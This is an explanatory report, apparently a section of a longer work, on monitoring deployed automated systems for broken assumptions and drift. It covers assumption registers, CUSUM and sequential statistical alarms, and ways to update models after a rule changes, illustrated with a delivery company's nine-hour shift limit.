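In the case without an alarm, the program treats the whole journey as one line, reads the first point and ignores the rest. Every number it reads is plausible, so the monitor finds no violation. If the input ended with a count of the readings, the monitor could detect that some were missing.

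Sokolsky and colleagues check before deployment that the monitor will raise no alarm when the input satisfies the assumption, but they have no matching guarantee that it will catch every harmful change. The delivery company's monitor could also miss such changes. If the drivers' phone app clocks them out automatically at the planned finishing time, recorded hours will always equal planned hours, and a monitor that relies on the app will never detect a late finish.

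Separating A from G also helps people repair the right part. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies such contracts to AI agents by checking the sequence of software tools an agent calls. In one example, a policy service must supply valid authorisation information, and the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service supplies an outdated limit and the agent refunds too much, the assumption has failed, and retraining the agent would not help.

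### Established, violated or unknown

An alarm that is either on or off has no way to represent missing information. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, a paper about checking proofs while a system runs, argues that an *applicability monitor* needs three verdicts. Its job is to determine whether a proof still applies. A proof that property P follows from assumptions A₁ to Aₙ remains valid whatever happens, but it supports a claim about a real system only while the assumptions are true of that system. The monitor therefore classes each assumption as one of the following:

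- Established: current evidence supports it.
- Violated: the evidence shows that it is false.
- Unknown: the evidence is missing, out of date, ambiguous or of uncertain origin.

If the depot's gate reader breaks on a Monday, a monitor that reports only violations will report none all week, just as it would if every driver had gone home on time. The company could take the lack of reports as evidence that drivers finished on time only if it had shown that the monitor catches every violation, and with a broken reader it catches none. The company therefore needs a separate response to an "unknown" result, such as planning shorter shifts until the reader works again.

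Three verdicts are also standard in *runtime verification*, the field concerned with checking programs as they run. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes them as true, false and a question mark. The question mark differs from Gopinath's "unknown" because it means that the events so far are not enough to decide between true and false. If a driver has worked 30 hours by Wednesday, even perfect records cannot show whether the week's total will stay within 48.

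Gopinath also distinguishes detecting a failure from preventing its consequences. If an assumption is true at the moment of a check, it may still fail before the next one. To prevent harm in between, the company needs a margin. Suppose it plans shifts of at most 8 hours 45 minutes, which is 15 minutes below the limit. Every *T* days it measures how late drivers finish, and if any driver is more than *c* minutes late it shortens the shifts within *d* days. If lateness can grow by at most *g* minutes a day, every shift stays lawful as long as

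*c* + *g*(*T* + *d*) ≤ 15

With growth of one minute a day, weekly checks and two days to respond, a threshold of five minutes is low enough, because the total reaches at most 5 + 1 × (7 + 2) = 14 minutes by the end of the response period.

But the growth rate is also an assumption. A move to a new warehouse can add an hour's queue overnight, so even a daily check would come too late for the first drivers affected. When an assumption can fail this fast, the system has to check it each time it acts. For example, the scheduler could look up a driver's hours immediately before it assigns extra parcels, and block the assignment if it would make the shift too long.

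The response to a failed assumption must also not depend on that assumption. While the gate reader is broken, the company cannot protect drivers by sending them home when the reader shows nine hours. Stopping is not always safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, a driver who reaches the limit on a motorway needs somewhere to stop or somebody to take over.

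Gopinath has not built such a monitor and presents these as obligations for whoever deploys a system. The paper's computer-checked theorems cover how separately verified parts combine, but do not show that any real system satisfies its assumptions.

A safety guarantee that depends on many assumptions can be weak even when each assumption is well supported. If safety depends on 20 assumptions and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true could be as low as 80 per cent, because the 1 per cent risks can add up. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) combines the confidence of several monitors into one estimate of the chance that a system is safe.

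### An assumption register for the scheduler

People can know about an assumption, and even have data on it, without being ready to act when it fails. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for the US Congress, the designers had expected the system to run for only a few hours at one location. Its computer lost a little precision when it converted the time since start-up, so the area it searched for a missile shifted further the longer it ran. After more than 100 hours of running, the shift at Dhahran had reached about 687 metres.

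Two weeks earlier, the Army had received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Tracking fails at 50 per cent, and the shift is proportional to time, so the system would fail after about 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Army officials did not work this out, because they presumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. Restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time, would have prevented the problem. The computer already counted the time since start-up, but nobody had set a limit after which the crew had to restart it.

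Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, recommends that an organisation record in advance how and when someone will check each assumption, what they will do if it is false, and who is responsible. Leveson selects assumptions by whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. This avoids relying on probability estimates, which are often badly wrong.

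*Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) includes a register of this kind for British road safety. One entry records the assumption that a car can automatically call the emergency services after a crash. The indicator is the share of eligible crashes in which the car's data arrive, and the operations manager at the emergency call centre is responsible for monitoring it. The method requires thresholds, but the example register has none. It also has no deadlines for corrective action. The case study demonstrates the format but does not test whether using it prevents deaths.

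The delivery company's register could look like this once it has adopted the nine-hour limit and the 15-minute margin:

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response | Deadline | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers finish at most 15 minutes later than planned | Gate times, compared with the plan every week | Any driver more than 5 minutes late | Shorten planned shifts | Two days | Depot manager |
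| Extra parcels do not lengthen a shift | Driver's hours, looked up before each reassignment | New finishing time later than planned | Give the parcels to another driver | Before the message goes out | Duty dispatcher |
| Drivers take the breaks in the plan | Van movements during planned breaks | Movement in over 2% of breaks | Allow more time for each stop | One week | Fleet manager |
| The limit is nine hours of loading, driving and delivering | New statutes, rulings and official guidance, read every working day | Any relevant change | Lawyer restates the rule and an engineer changes the code | Before a new law applies; the same day for a ruling | Company lawyer |
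| Drivers who are too tired to continue will say so | Confidential interviews by an outside doctor | A report of pressure to carry on, or no interviews for six months | Cut shifts by an hour and investigate | Next day | Head of safety |

No sensor can check the assumption about tired drivers. A month without complaints could mean the drivers are well rested or afraid to speak. El Badaoui and colleagues recommend audits or documents for assumptions that nobody can observe directly. The doctor's interviews are weaker evidence than a gate time, and they go out of date. After six months without a new interview, the verdict becomes "unknown", which triggers the same response as a worrying interview.

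The company also has to control who can change a threshold. Leveson describes the chemical plant at Bhopal in India before its catastrophic gas leak in 1984. The plant was losing money, and its staff turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool. They then raised the threshold of the temperature alarm, which removed the early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found many of the plant's faults, but the owner did not make sure anyone corrected them. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to be responsible for monitoring and action. At the delivery company, this could mean that the depot manager, who has parcels to deliver, cannot change the five-minute threshold alone.

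### Gradual movement towards a boundary

Bhopal fits a model that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1997. People under pressure to save money and effort keep adapting how they work. Each change succeeds locally, but together they can move an organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to measure this movement in software that is changing.

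The main experiment concerns retries. When one program's request to another fails, trying again may rescue it but also adds work, so engineers limit the share of attempts that may be retries. If *r* is that share and ρ is the limit, the margin is *m* = ρ − *r*, and its change is

Δ*m* = Δρ − Δ*r*

The margin can therefore shrink because the software retries more or because somebody has tightened the limit, and the monitor reports the two separately.

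Krasnovsky recorded eight runs of a demonstration online shop, each lasting just over three minutes, with scripted faults. During the runs, the number of attempts allowed rose from two to three, components split, merged or replaced one another, and the limits changed. The extra attempt kept 667 requests from failing, which is the kind of local success that Rasmussen had in mind.

A monitor that kept its original description of the system could assess only 129 of 362 cases, and it got 80 of those 129 completely right. With an up-to-date description, it assessed 304 cases, all correctly. A simpler monitor with the same updates did equally well, so the improvement came from keeping the description current, not from the first monitor's more complex mathematics.

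The history of a measurement also provides information that a single reading cannot. In two of the runs, retries made up 16.7 per cent of attempts under a limit of 50 per cent, but the share had been rising in one and falling in the other. When Krasnovsky reassessed one of these readings with a limit of 20 per cent, the margin shrank from 33.3 percentage points to 3.3, although the software's behaviour had not changed.

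A separate experiment compared 250 runs in which computing power gradually moved between components with 250 matching runs in which it did not. Two versions of a standard statistical alarm detected every shift. The version that compared ratios between the components' shares was about 50 seconds faster on average than the one that used the shares themselves. With a stricter threshold that gave both versions the same number of false alarms, it was about 39 seconds faster.

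These experiments measured movement towards declared limits. Krasnovsky acknowledges that nobody has yet linked those limits to service failures or tested the projected paths as forecasts. The experiments did not measure commercial pressure, which drives the movement in Rasmussen's model.

The delivery company would also learn little about planned hours from this method, because an optimiser reaches its limit on the first night. Gradual change is more likely in things the specification leaves out, such as the breaks drivers actually take.

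### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A register's main weakness is that it covers only the assumptions somebody thought of. Even specialists who prove guarantees leave some out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) catalogues 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, such as robots. More than half of the labels given to these assumptions were about mathematical models. Only 8.5 per cent were about sensing and perception, although a robot must detect an obstacle to avoid it. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, partly because the survey excluded research on how people interact with such systems.

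Language models can suggest missing assumptions. The tool in *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) found 78 per cent of the assumptions on a reference list, and 81 per cent of its suggestions were correct. These figures probably overstate how well it would find assumptions that everyone has missed, because a language model helped to write the list. The tool also starts from ambiguous words in a requirement, such as "quickly" or "securely". The rule "no shift may last longer than nine hours" has no such word, and nothing else in it would lead a reader to think of a queue at the warehouse.

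When people search for warning signs in a structured way, they can find more than they routinely use. Leveson cites a trial at a drinking-water plant that identified 43 warning signs, only six of which the staff had been using. The managers considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. The trial could not show how many signs the search had missed.

The company could roughly estimate how many assumptions the scheduler relies on with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two people list the assumptions independently. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second person has found half of the first person's assumptions. If the second person has also found about half of all the assumptions, the total is about 30, of which the two have found 25. The estimate is probably too low, because both people are likely to miss the same obscure assumptions.

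Monitoring the requirement itself can show that an assumption is missing from both lists. Suppose the specification and the listed assumptions are together supposed to guarantee that drivers stop after nine hours, but some drivers work ten. If the plans were lawful and every listed assumption was true, the list must be incomplete. The company can learn this without having thought of a warehouse queue, but only after somebody has worked too long. Leveson advises investigators to ask why the missing assumption was not on the list, because the same flaw in the process may have caused other omissions.

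This protection fails when the engineers make the same omission in the monitor. Gate times include the two hours a driver spends waiting at the depot for the afternoon's parcels. But if nobody at the company realises that waiting now counts as work, the engineers will subtract those hours before comparing the total with the limit.

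## What can statistical alarms detect, and what do they miss?

A statistical alarm can reveal a problem nobody thought to enter in the delivery company's assumption register. It tracks a number, such as accident reports per week, and sounds when that number changes by more than chance would explain. It responds only to changes that affect that number, so the company has to choose carefully what to count.

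### CUSUM and the choice of what to count

The statistician E. S. Page described one of the oldest of these alarms, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest count and k is an allowance, set between the normal count and a count that would worry the company. The alarm sounds when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. A week with a count below k lowers Sₜ, but never below zero, so a year of low counts cannot build up a negative total that hides a later rise.

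Suppose the company runs 1,000 shifts and normally receives 10 accident reports a week. It sets k to 20 and h to 50. Then a long heatwave makes the drivers more tired, and reports rise to about 30 a week. The law still allows ten-hour shifts, and the scheduler still plans them. A second chart counts planned shifts that break the ten-hour limit.

| Week of the heatwave | Accident reports | CUSUM for accidents | Breaches of the limit |
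|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 50 (alarm) | 0 |

The second chart would stay flat all summer, because the scheduler never breaks the limit in its code. The company therefore needs to monitor outcomes as well as compliance.

By the time the alarm sounds, there have been 100 more accident reports than usual. Lowering h to 20 would trigger the alarm in the second week. If accidents happened independently, false alarms would still be extremely rare. But one icy morning can cause dozens of accidents, which is a reason to keep h higher. If reports rose only from 10 to 18 a week, the sum would mostly stay near zero, because 18 is below the allowance, k. With k lowered to 14, the sum would grow by about four a week.

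The accident chart can also miss a change in the law. If parliament lowers the limit to nine hours in a mild year, drivers are no more tired than before, so accident reports stay at 10 and neither chart shows a change.

### Checking continuously without more false alarms

The error rate is the natural number to track for a learned model such as the shift classifier. The company will want to check it often, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check. If a test has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm at any one check, somebody who checks every day will probably get a false alarm eventually.

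Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate this with simulated tosses of a biased coin. A standard statistical bound had a false-alarm rate of about the intended 10 per cent when they checked it once, but the rate soon rose above that when they rechecked it as data arrived. Dividing the 10 per cent among all future checks keeps the overall rate within the limit, but makes the test much worse at detecting real changes.

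They propose a test that remains valid however often anyone looks at it:

1. Before launch, measure the model's error rate on labelled cases and calculate an upper bound, U.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound, Lₜ, on the error rate in use. The method makes these bounds wide enough to be valid at all times at once.
3. Sound the alarm when Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the largest increase the company will tolerate.

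If the error rate has not risen by more than ε, the probability that the alarm *ever* sounds is at most δ, which the company chooses. For example, if U is 3 per cent and ε is five percentage points, the alarm sounds once the data show that the error rate is above 8 per cent. The guarantee requires independent cases and a bounded measure of error, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It also requires the true answers, although these may arrive late.

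Because the test measures errors, it ignores harmless changes in the data. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on altered ones. Moving the digits within the frame was the only change that consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although to a person it looks less damaging than blurring the digits or drawing zigzags across them.

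However, a long record of few errors can delay the alarm. When the data may keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since launch. Suppose the classifier has judged 10,000 shifts with a 2 per cent error rate, which then jumps to 20 per cent. The average does not pass 8 per cent until the classifier has judged another 5,000 shifts. If the jump had come after only 1,000 shifts, the average would have reached 8 per cent after 500 more.

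One solution is to start a new test at every case and raise the alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually happen, but on average the first comes after at least 1/δ cases. With 1,000 shifts a week, a company that will accept one false alarm every 20 weeks needs a δ of 1/20,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method, which has a shorter expected delay when the increase in error is larger.

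### Betting that something has changed

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm built from bets. For each new labelled case, the program measures how strange it is, for example by how far the model's prediction was from the truth. It then calculates *p*, roughly the share of cases at least as strange. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

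An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that this is no longer so. Each case multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + ε(*p* − 0.5)

where ε, which here is the direction of the bet, can be −1, 0 or 1. With ε at −1, the gambler is betting on strange cases. A case with *p* = 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and one with *p* = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Fourteen cases in a row at 0.1 would turn £1 into £111. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever turning £1 into £*c* is at most 1/*c*, so an alarm at £100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever sounding falsely.

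A simple version of this alarm would also sound for harmless changes. WATCH therefore runs a second set of bets on the inputs alone. When these show that the inputs have changed, the program gives more weight to the earlier cases that resemble the new ones and carries on. Comparing the two sets of bets also helps with diagnosis. Prinster and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from a patient's age:

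| What changes | Bets on inputs | Main alarm | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, whom the model knows well | win | silent | harmless change in inputs |
| Patients much older than any in the training data | win | sounds | inputs too unfamiliar to adjust for |
| A new microbe that is severe in children | do not win | sounds | concept drift |

A new legal limit would resemble the microbe example, because the correct labels would change while the shifts stayed the same. WATCH could detect the change quickly, but only if the person supplying the labels applies the new law.

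In tests on three datasets with concept drift, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, 603 and 803 with the same limit on false alarms. The simple betting alarm was as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting did not cause this difference. The difference was much smaller between versions designed to restart. WATCH's version was clearly faster on one dataset, slightly faster on another and about equal on the third.

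Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their general theorem by adding a missing assumption, that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. They found the gap while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The correction does not affect their experiments, because the test they ran already assumes independent cases. The delivery company should be more careful about assuming independence, since a week of snow affects hundreds of neighbouring shifts in the same way.

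### When the true answers arrive late or never

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes correct labels as costly and slow to obtain in medicine, and suggests substitutes produced by rules of thumb, knowledge bases or other models. These substitutes may share the mistakes of the model under test.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce this danger by combining many substitute labels with a few true ones. A second model supplies substitute labels for all the cases. The program then uses the true labels to measure how far the substitutes distort the estimated error rate, and corrects for the difference.

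For example, a lawyer might check a random sample of the company's shifts. Judged by the second model's labels, the classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time on both the checked and the unchecked shifts, but the lawyer finds that it is wrong on 9 per cent of the checked ones. Adding that gap to the rate for the unchecked shifts gives an estimate of 1 + (9 − 1) = 9 per cent. The guarantee against false alarms holds however bad the second model is. But if that model's labels reflect only the old law, the company learns about the new law only from the lawyer's checks.

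In a test with increasingly noisy images, each step had one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm modestly earlier than a method that used only the true labels, at about step 760 compared with 800. A method that used no true labels never raised it.

Some methods use no new labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between plausible versions of a model, on the theory that they will disagree more on inputs the model handles poorly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict how large the first one's errors will be. The second model can be inaccurate as long as it separates most of the large errors from the small ones, so that the monitor can count how many new cases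 fall in the high-error group.

The test used US census data and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model was trained on data from one state in 2014 and applied to other states and years. The method detected 48 per cent of the harmful changes, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1 per cent of the harmful changes. The formal guarantee against false alarms depends on harmless cases not falling into the high-error group more often than before, which nobody can check without labels.

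### Why an alarm on inputs misses a changed norm

Although the legal limit has fallen from ten hours to nine, the shifts that the company's classifier classifies in March may be just like those in February. If so, an alarm that uses only the inputs sounds as often as it would have without the reform. If its false-alarm probability is 5 per cent, it "detects" the reform at most 5 per cent of the time, by coincidence, and neither more data nor a better algorithm can help.

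The same is true of alarms based on the classifier's verdicts, its confidence or its disagreement with other models, since all of these are calculated from the inputs. Two classifiers trained under the old law will confidently agree that a nine-and-a-half-hour shift is lawful. The error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues would fail in the same way, because it learned to recognise mistakes under the old rule.

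Two experiments confirm the argument. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) changed the correct answers in ten datasets without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the datasets the detector could hardly distinguish the changed data from unchanged data. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), changes of this kind had no effect at all on any substitute measure of performance.

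A reform can still set off an input alarm indirectly. If drivers hear about the new limit and refuse longer shifts, the recorded hours change. But the alarm would also sound in December, when parcels increase and the law stays the same, so the company cannot tell from the alarm alone whether a norm has changed.

### Two applied designs

Prom is a tool that flags individual predictions that look unreliable. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) applies it to 13 models that analyse computer programs or make them run faster. Such models perform worse as code changes. One bug detector scored above 0.8 out of 1 on code from the same years as its training data, but below 0.3 on later code.

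For each new case, Prom finds similar cases with known answers and checks whether the model's prediction fits them. It then accepts or rejects the prediction by a vote of four scoring methods. On average, Prom flagged 96.2 per cent of the "drifting samples" (new cases that the model got wrong) and about 14 per cent of the cases that the model got right. Developers then found the correct answers for at most 5 per cent of the flagged cases and retrained the models. In the four classification tasks, average performance had fallen from 0.84 to 0.54 on new cases, and retraining raised it to 0.81.

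The average includes easier and harder tasks. Prom caught every mistake the bug detectors made, but they were wrong on about 86 per cent of the new code, so flagging everything would also have caught every mistake and would usually have been right. Prom did worse on a task with only two possible answers, where 58 per cent of its decisions to accept or reject a prediction were correct. The company's shift classifier also has only two possible answers. After a reform, a shift of nine and a half hours would resemble many known cases labelled "lawful", so Prom would have no basis for flagging it.

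The second design monitors the cost of breaking a constraint. In *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a controller runs a simulated bioreactor that makes antibodies for medicine. At least 35 per cent of the product must carry a particular form of sugar, or the manufacturer has to reject it. Running at exactly 35 per cent is most profitable, but small disturbances then keep pushing the product below the limit.

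The controller therefore keeps a safety margin. It tries slightly larger and smaller margins, moves towards whichever costs less, and stops when the margin settles. It records the average cost at that point as a baseline, J\*. After every 48 readings, or four hours, it calculates the new average cost, J, and learns the margin again if

|J − J\*| > 0.1 × J\*

The margin cut the average cost from 1.34 to 0.53. The researchers then made the disturbances 30 per cent smaller. At the next check the cost was outside the permitted range, and the controller reduced its margin from 0.026 to 0.021, which lowered the cost to 0.38. The check can therefore also detect a margin that has become too cautious. But the researchers tested only one such change, in a simulation, and the 10 per cent threshold comes with no guarantee about false alarms.

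In the notation used for the scheduler, this controller adapts when W changes but not when R does. If regulators raised the minimum from 35 to 38 per cent, the controller would keep measuring violations from 35 per cent. The recorded cost would stay at 0.53, and nothing would trigger new learning. Like the methods that reset an outdated dual variable, it needs somebody to supply the new limit.

### Signals from outside the data

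Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, expresses the aim of maintenance as a condition that must hold at every time *t*:

cₜ ∈ A(Sₜ)

Here cₜ is the running system, Sₜ is the specification as it should be at time t, and A(Sₜ) is the set of systems that Sₜ would accept. Alenezi notes that the specification's test data and thresholds must keep up with changes in both the environment and regulation. An alarm that compares the system with a stored specification cannot make these updates, so people must make them.

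| Signal | What it can reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that no chart measures | They come from people who notice a problem, know where to report it and feel safe doing so |
| Appeals | Individual decisions that may be wrong | People rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour |
| Overrides | Cases where staff disagree with the system | They reflect the staff's own incentives and become rarer when overriding takes effort |
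| Court rulings | A new meaning for an unchanged text | They cover only disputes that somebody could afford to bring and did not settle |
| Legal amendments | A new rule and its starting date | They leave out whatever the legislature has not yet dealt with |

The number of complaints depends on people's willingness to complain as well as on the number of problems. Suppose 200 drivers a week feel dangerously tired and 5 per cent of them report it, giving 10 reports. If the company adds a reporting button to the drivers' app and the share rises to 15 per cent, there will be 30 reports. A CUSUM chart with the earlier settings would raise an alarm after about five weeks, although the drivers are no more tired. Accident reports can mislead in the same way, so the company should also count something that drivers do not have to report, such as repairs to vans.

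When few people appeal, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to the share of decisions that were wrong. Suppose the company uses its classifier to decide claims for compensation and refuses 1,000 of them. Twenty drivers appeal and ten win. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent, because nobody has reviewed the other 980. Having a lawyer review a random sample of those would remove most of the bias and supply the labels that a sequential test needs.

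Overrides need separate counts for each direction. In a normal week, dispatchers might lengthen 20 shifts to get parcels out and shorten five because a driver looks tired. In a heatwave, they might lengthen five and shorten 20. The total is 25 both times, so a chart of total overrides would not show the change.

Rulings and amendments are different because a single one can be enough to signal drift, so the company should read a new statute without waiting for a sum to build up. Many amendments change only the wording, so it will still get a kind of false alarm. A court ruling may never come, as when the federal case against RealPage ended in a settlement.

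Until a court or parliament records a change in a norm, the company has only the more biased signals. These cannot prove that the norm has changed, but they can help the company decide what to investigate. If dispatchers start shortening shifts on hot days, a manager can ask them why before the accident chart reaches 50.

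## How can a deployed system be made to follow a revised norm?

How to update a system depends on how it stores the norm. The limit in the delivery company's scheduler is set in a line of code, so an engineer can change the 10 to a 9 in a minute. A classifier that is given the rule as text needs the revised text. A model that learned the limit from examples has it spread across its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can find the 10 and edit it. Such a model needs *realignment*, which means changing a trained model so that it follows a revised norm.

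### Supplying the rule as text

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a language model that takes a written policy and the content to be judged as input. A developer changes the norm by editing the policy. The delivery company could give such a model this rule: "A shift that starts before 1 March may last at most ten hours. A shift that starts on or after 1 March may last at most nine." The rule needs both limits because the company will still have to judge old shifts.

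A model may give too little weight to the policy text and answer from what it learned in training. On PolicyShiftBench, many image guardrails gave a picture the same verdict whatever policy applied. Song and colleagues trained their own guardrail, PolicyShiftGuard, in two stages to prevent this.

In the first stage, the model sees 3,000 examples, each with an image, seven policies and the correct answer. The program shuffles the order and the labels of the policies, so the model cannot learn, say, that the third policy is always about weapons. The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair show the same image, but one policy forbids it and the other allows it. Part of the training penalty is

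max(0, *m* − [*s*(*q*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻)])

where *s* is the model's score for the answer "block", *q*⁺ is the prompt with the forbidding policy, *q*⁻ is the prompt with the allowing one, and *m* is a margin. Suppose *m* is 1 and the model scores "block" at 3.0 under the forbidding policy and 2.8 under the other. It would probably block the image both times, and the penalty is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The penalty disappears only when the two scores are at least 1 apart, so a model that ignores the policy always pays it in full.

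This training happens only once, and later policy changes need no further training. For the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, the first stage took 1.7 hours and the second took 41 minutes on four high-end graphics processors (GPUs).

The pairwise penalty matters within the second stage. Without it, the larger model's average F1 fell from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2, instead of rising to 76.9. But most of the improvement in the Policy Shift Score came from the first stage, which raised it from 4.8 in the untrained model to about 70. The second stage brought it to 72.1, raising the score on unfamiliar policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowering it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. The smaller model did not improve on unfamiliar policies.

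A rule that reverses a familiar one is even harder for a model to follow. In the privacy category, every policy used in training blocked pictures of identity cards. One of the test policies, for a bank's identity check, allows only pictures of identity or bank cards. On that category of the test, the larger PolicyShiftGuard was right 15.3 per cent of the time. The untrained model was right 4.7 per cent of the time, so the training did not create the problem, but Gemini-3-Flash-Preview got 92.0 per cent. Lowering a limit from ten hours to nine does not reverse the rule, so editing the text would probably work. The company would have more reason to doubt an edit if parliament introduced a *minimum* shift length.

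### Editing a library of precedents

Some norms are hard to put into words, and a moderator may find it easier to say how particular cases should come out. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe CaseLaw, a system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that keeps the policy in a library of past decisions. It judges a new post as follows:

1. A model called NoteCap turns the post's text, images, video and sound into a structured summary. The summary includes the main claim, the topic and a few suspicious passages quoted word for word.
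2. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar numbers.
3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from the library.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own current label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own threshold for this.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a person.

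When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases by keyword and by similarity to a few examples, then relabel those cases without changing the models.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. The revised policy added exemptions, such as one for people who were only expressing heartbreak, and these changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives the average recall across the four levels, in per cent.

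| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84 | 83 |
| Class-RAG (a trained classifier with retrieved examples) | 79 | 66 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77 | 66 |
| Language model with a fixed set of precedents | 65 | 54 |
| Language model with the policy as text | 50 | 46 |

CaseLaw leads the fine-tuned model after the change, but the paper does not report whether anybody retrained that model on the new labels. The figures suggest that nobody did. If a fifth of the labels change and a model keeps giving its old answers, it stays right on about 77 per cent of the other four fifths, which is 62 per cent of all posts. A few of its old mistakes will also match the new labels, which brings the total close to the 66 per cent in the table. The experiment therefore shows that CaseLaw can adapt to a change through its library, but probably not that it beats a retrained model.

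Relabelling also takes work. If a fifth of a 40,000-case library needs a new label and each takes a moderator half a minute, twenty moderators would need a little over three hours. Finding the cases may be harder than relabelling them, and any case the search misses still counts towards the old policy. The experiment probably did not test the search, because the dataset already contained both labels for every post.

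Relabelling can also hurt performance, because it changes how many cases each label has. CaseLaw's average F1 was 83.8 when the four labels were equally common in the library and 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Exemptions move cases towards lower risk levels, so moderators may have to add new cases at the higher levels.

A precedent library would be a poor way to apply the nine-hour limit. For a shift of nine hours and one minute, the 16 most similar past shifts would include about as many just under nine hours as just over, so the vote would be nearly random. The library suits the court's ruling on waiting time better, because whether a driver was really free to leave the depot depends on many details, and a lawyer could settle typical cases one by one.

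### Sorting old training data

Suppose the company also has a chatbot that answers dispatchers' questions about shifts. It learned from *preference data*, in which each record contains a question, an answer people preferred and one they rejected. After the reform, some of these preferences are wrong. Collecting new ones would be slow and expensive, so *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, a method that reuses the old ones.

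TRACE begins by having a stronger language model judge both answers in each record against the new policy. The result determines what happens to the record:

| Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Action after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I plan a shift of nine and a half hours? | Yes | No | Reverse the preference |
| How long may a shift be? | Ten hours | Eleven hours | Discard both answers |
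| Can I plan a shift of eight hours? | Yes | No | Keep the preference |

The middle row shows why TRACE does not reverse every preference that has become wrong. "Eleven hours" is not right just because "ten hours" is now wrong. If both answers now comply with the policy, there is no reason to change the record, and TRACE keeps it unchanged, as Sen Sharma and colleagues explain in their conference slides.

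The next step gives each conflicting record a weight. Training on a record would push the model's weights in some direction, which mathematicians call a gradient. TRACE compares that direction, *g*ᵢ, with the direction *g* that a mixed sample of sorted records would push them:

*w*ᵢ = ⟨*g*, *g*ᵢ⟩

The product is large when the two directions agree. Records that would push the model the wrong way get a weight of zero.

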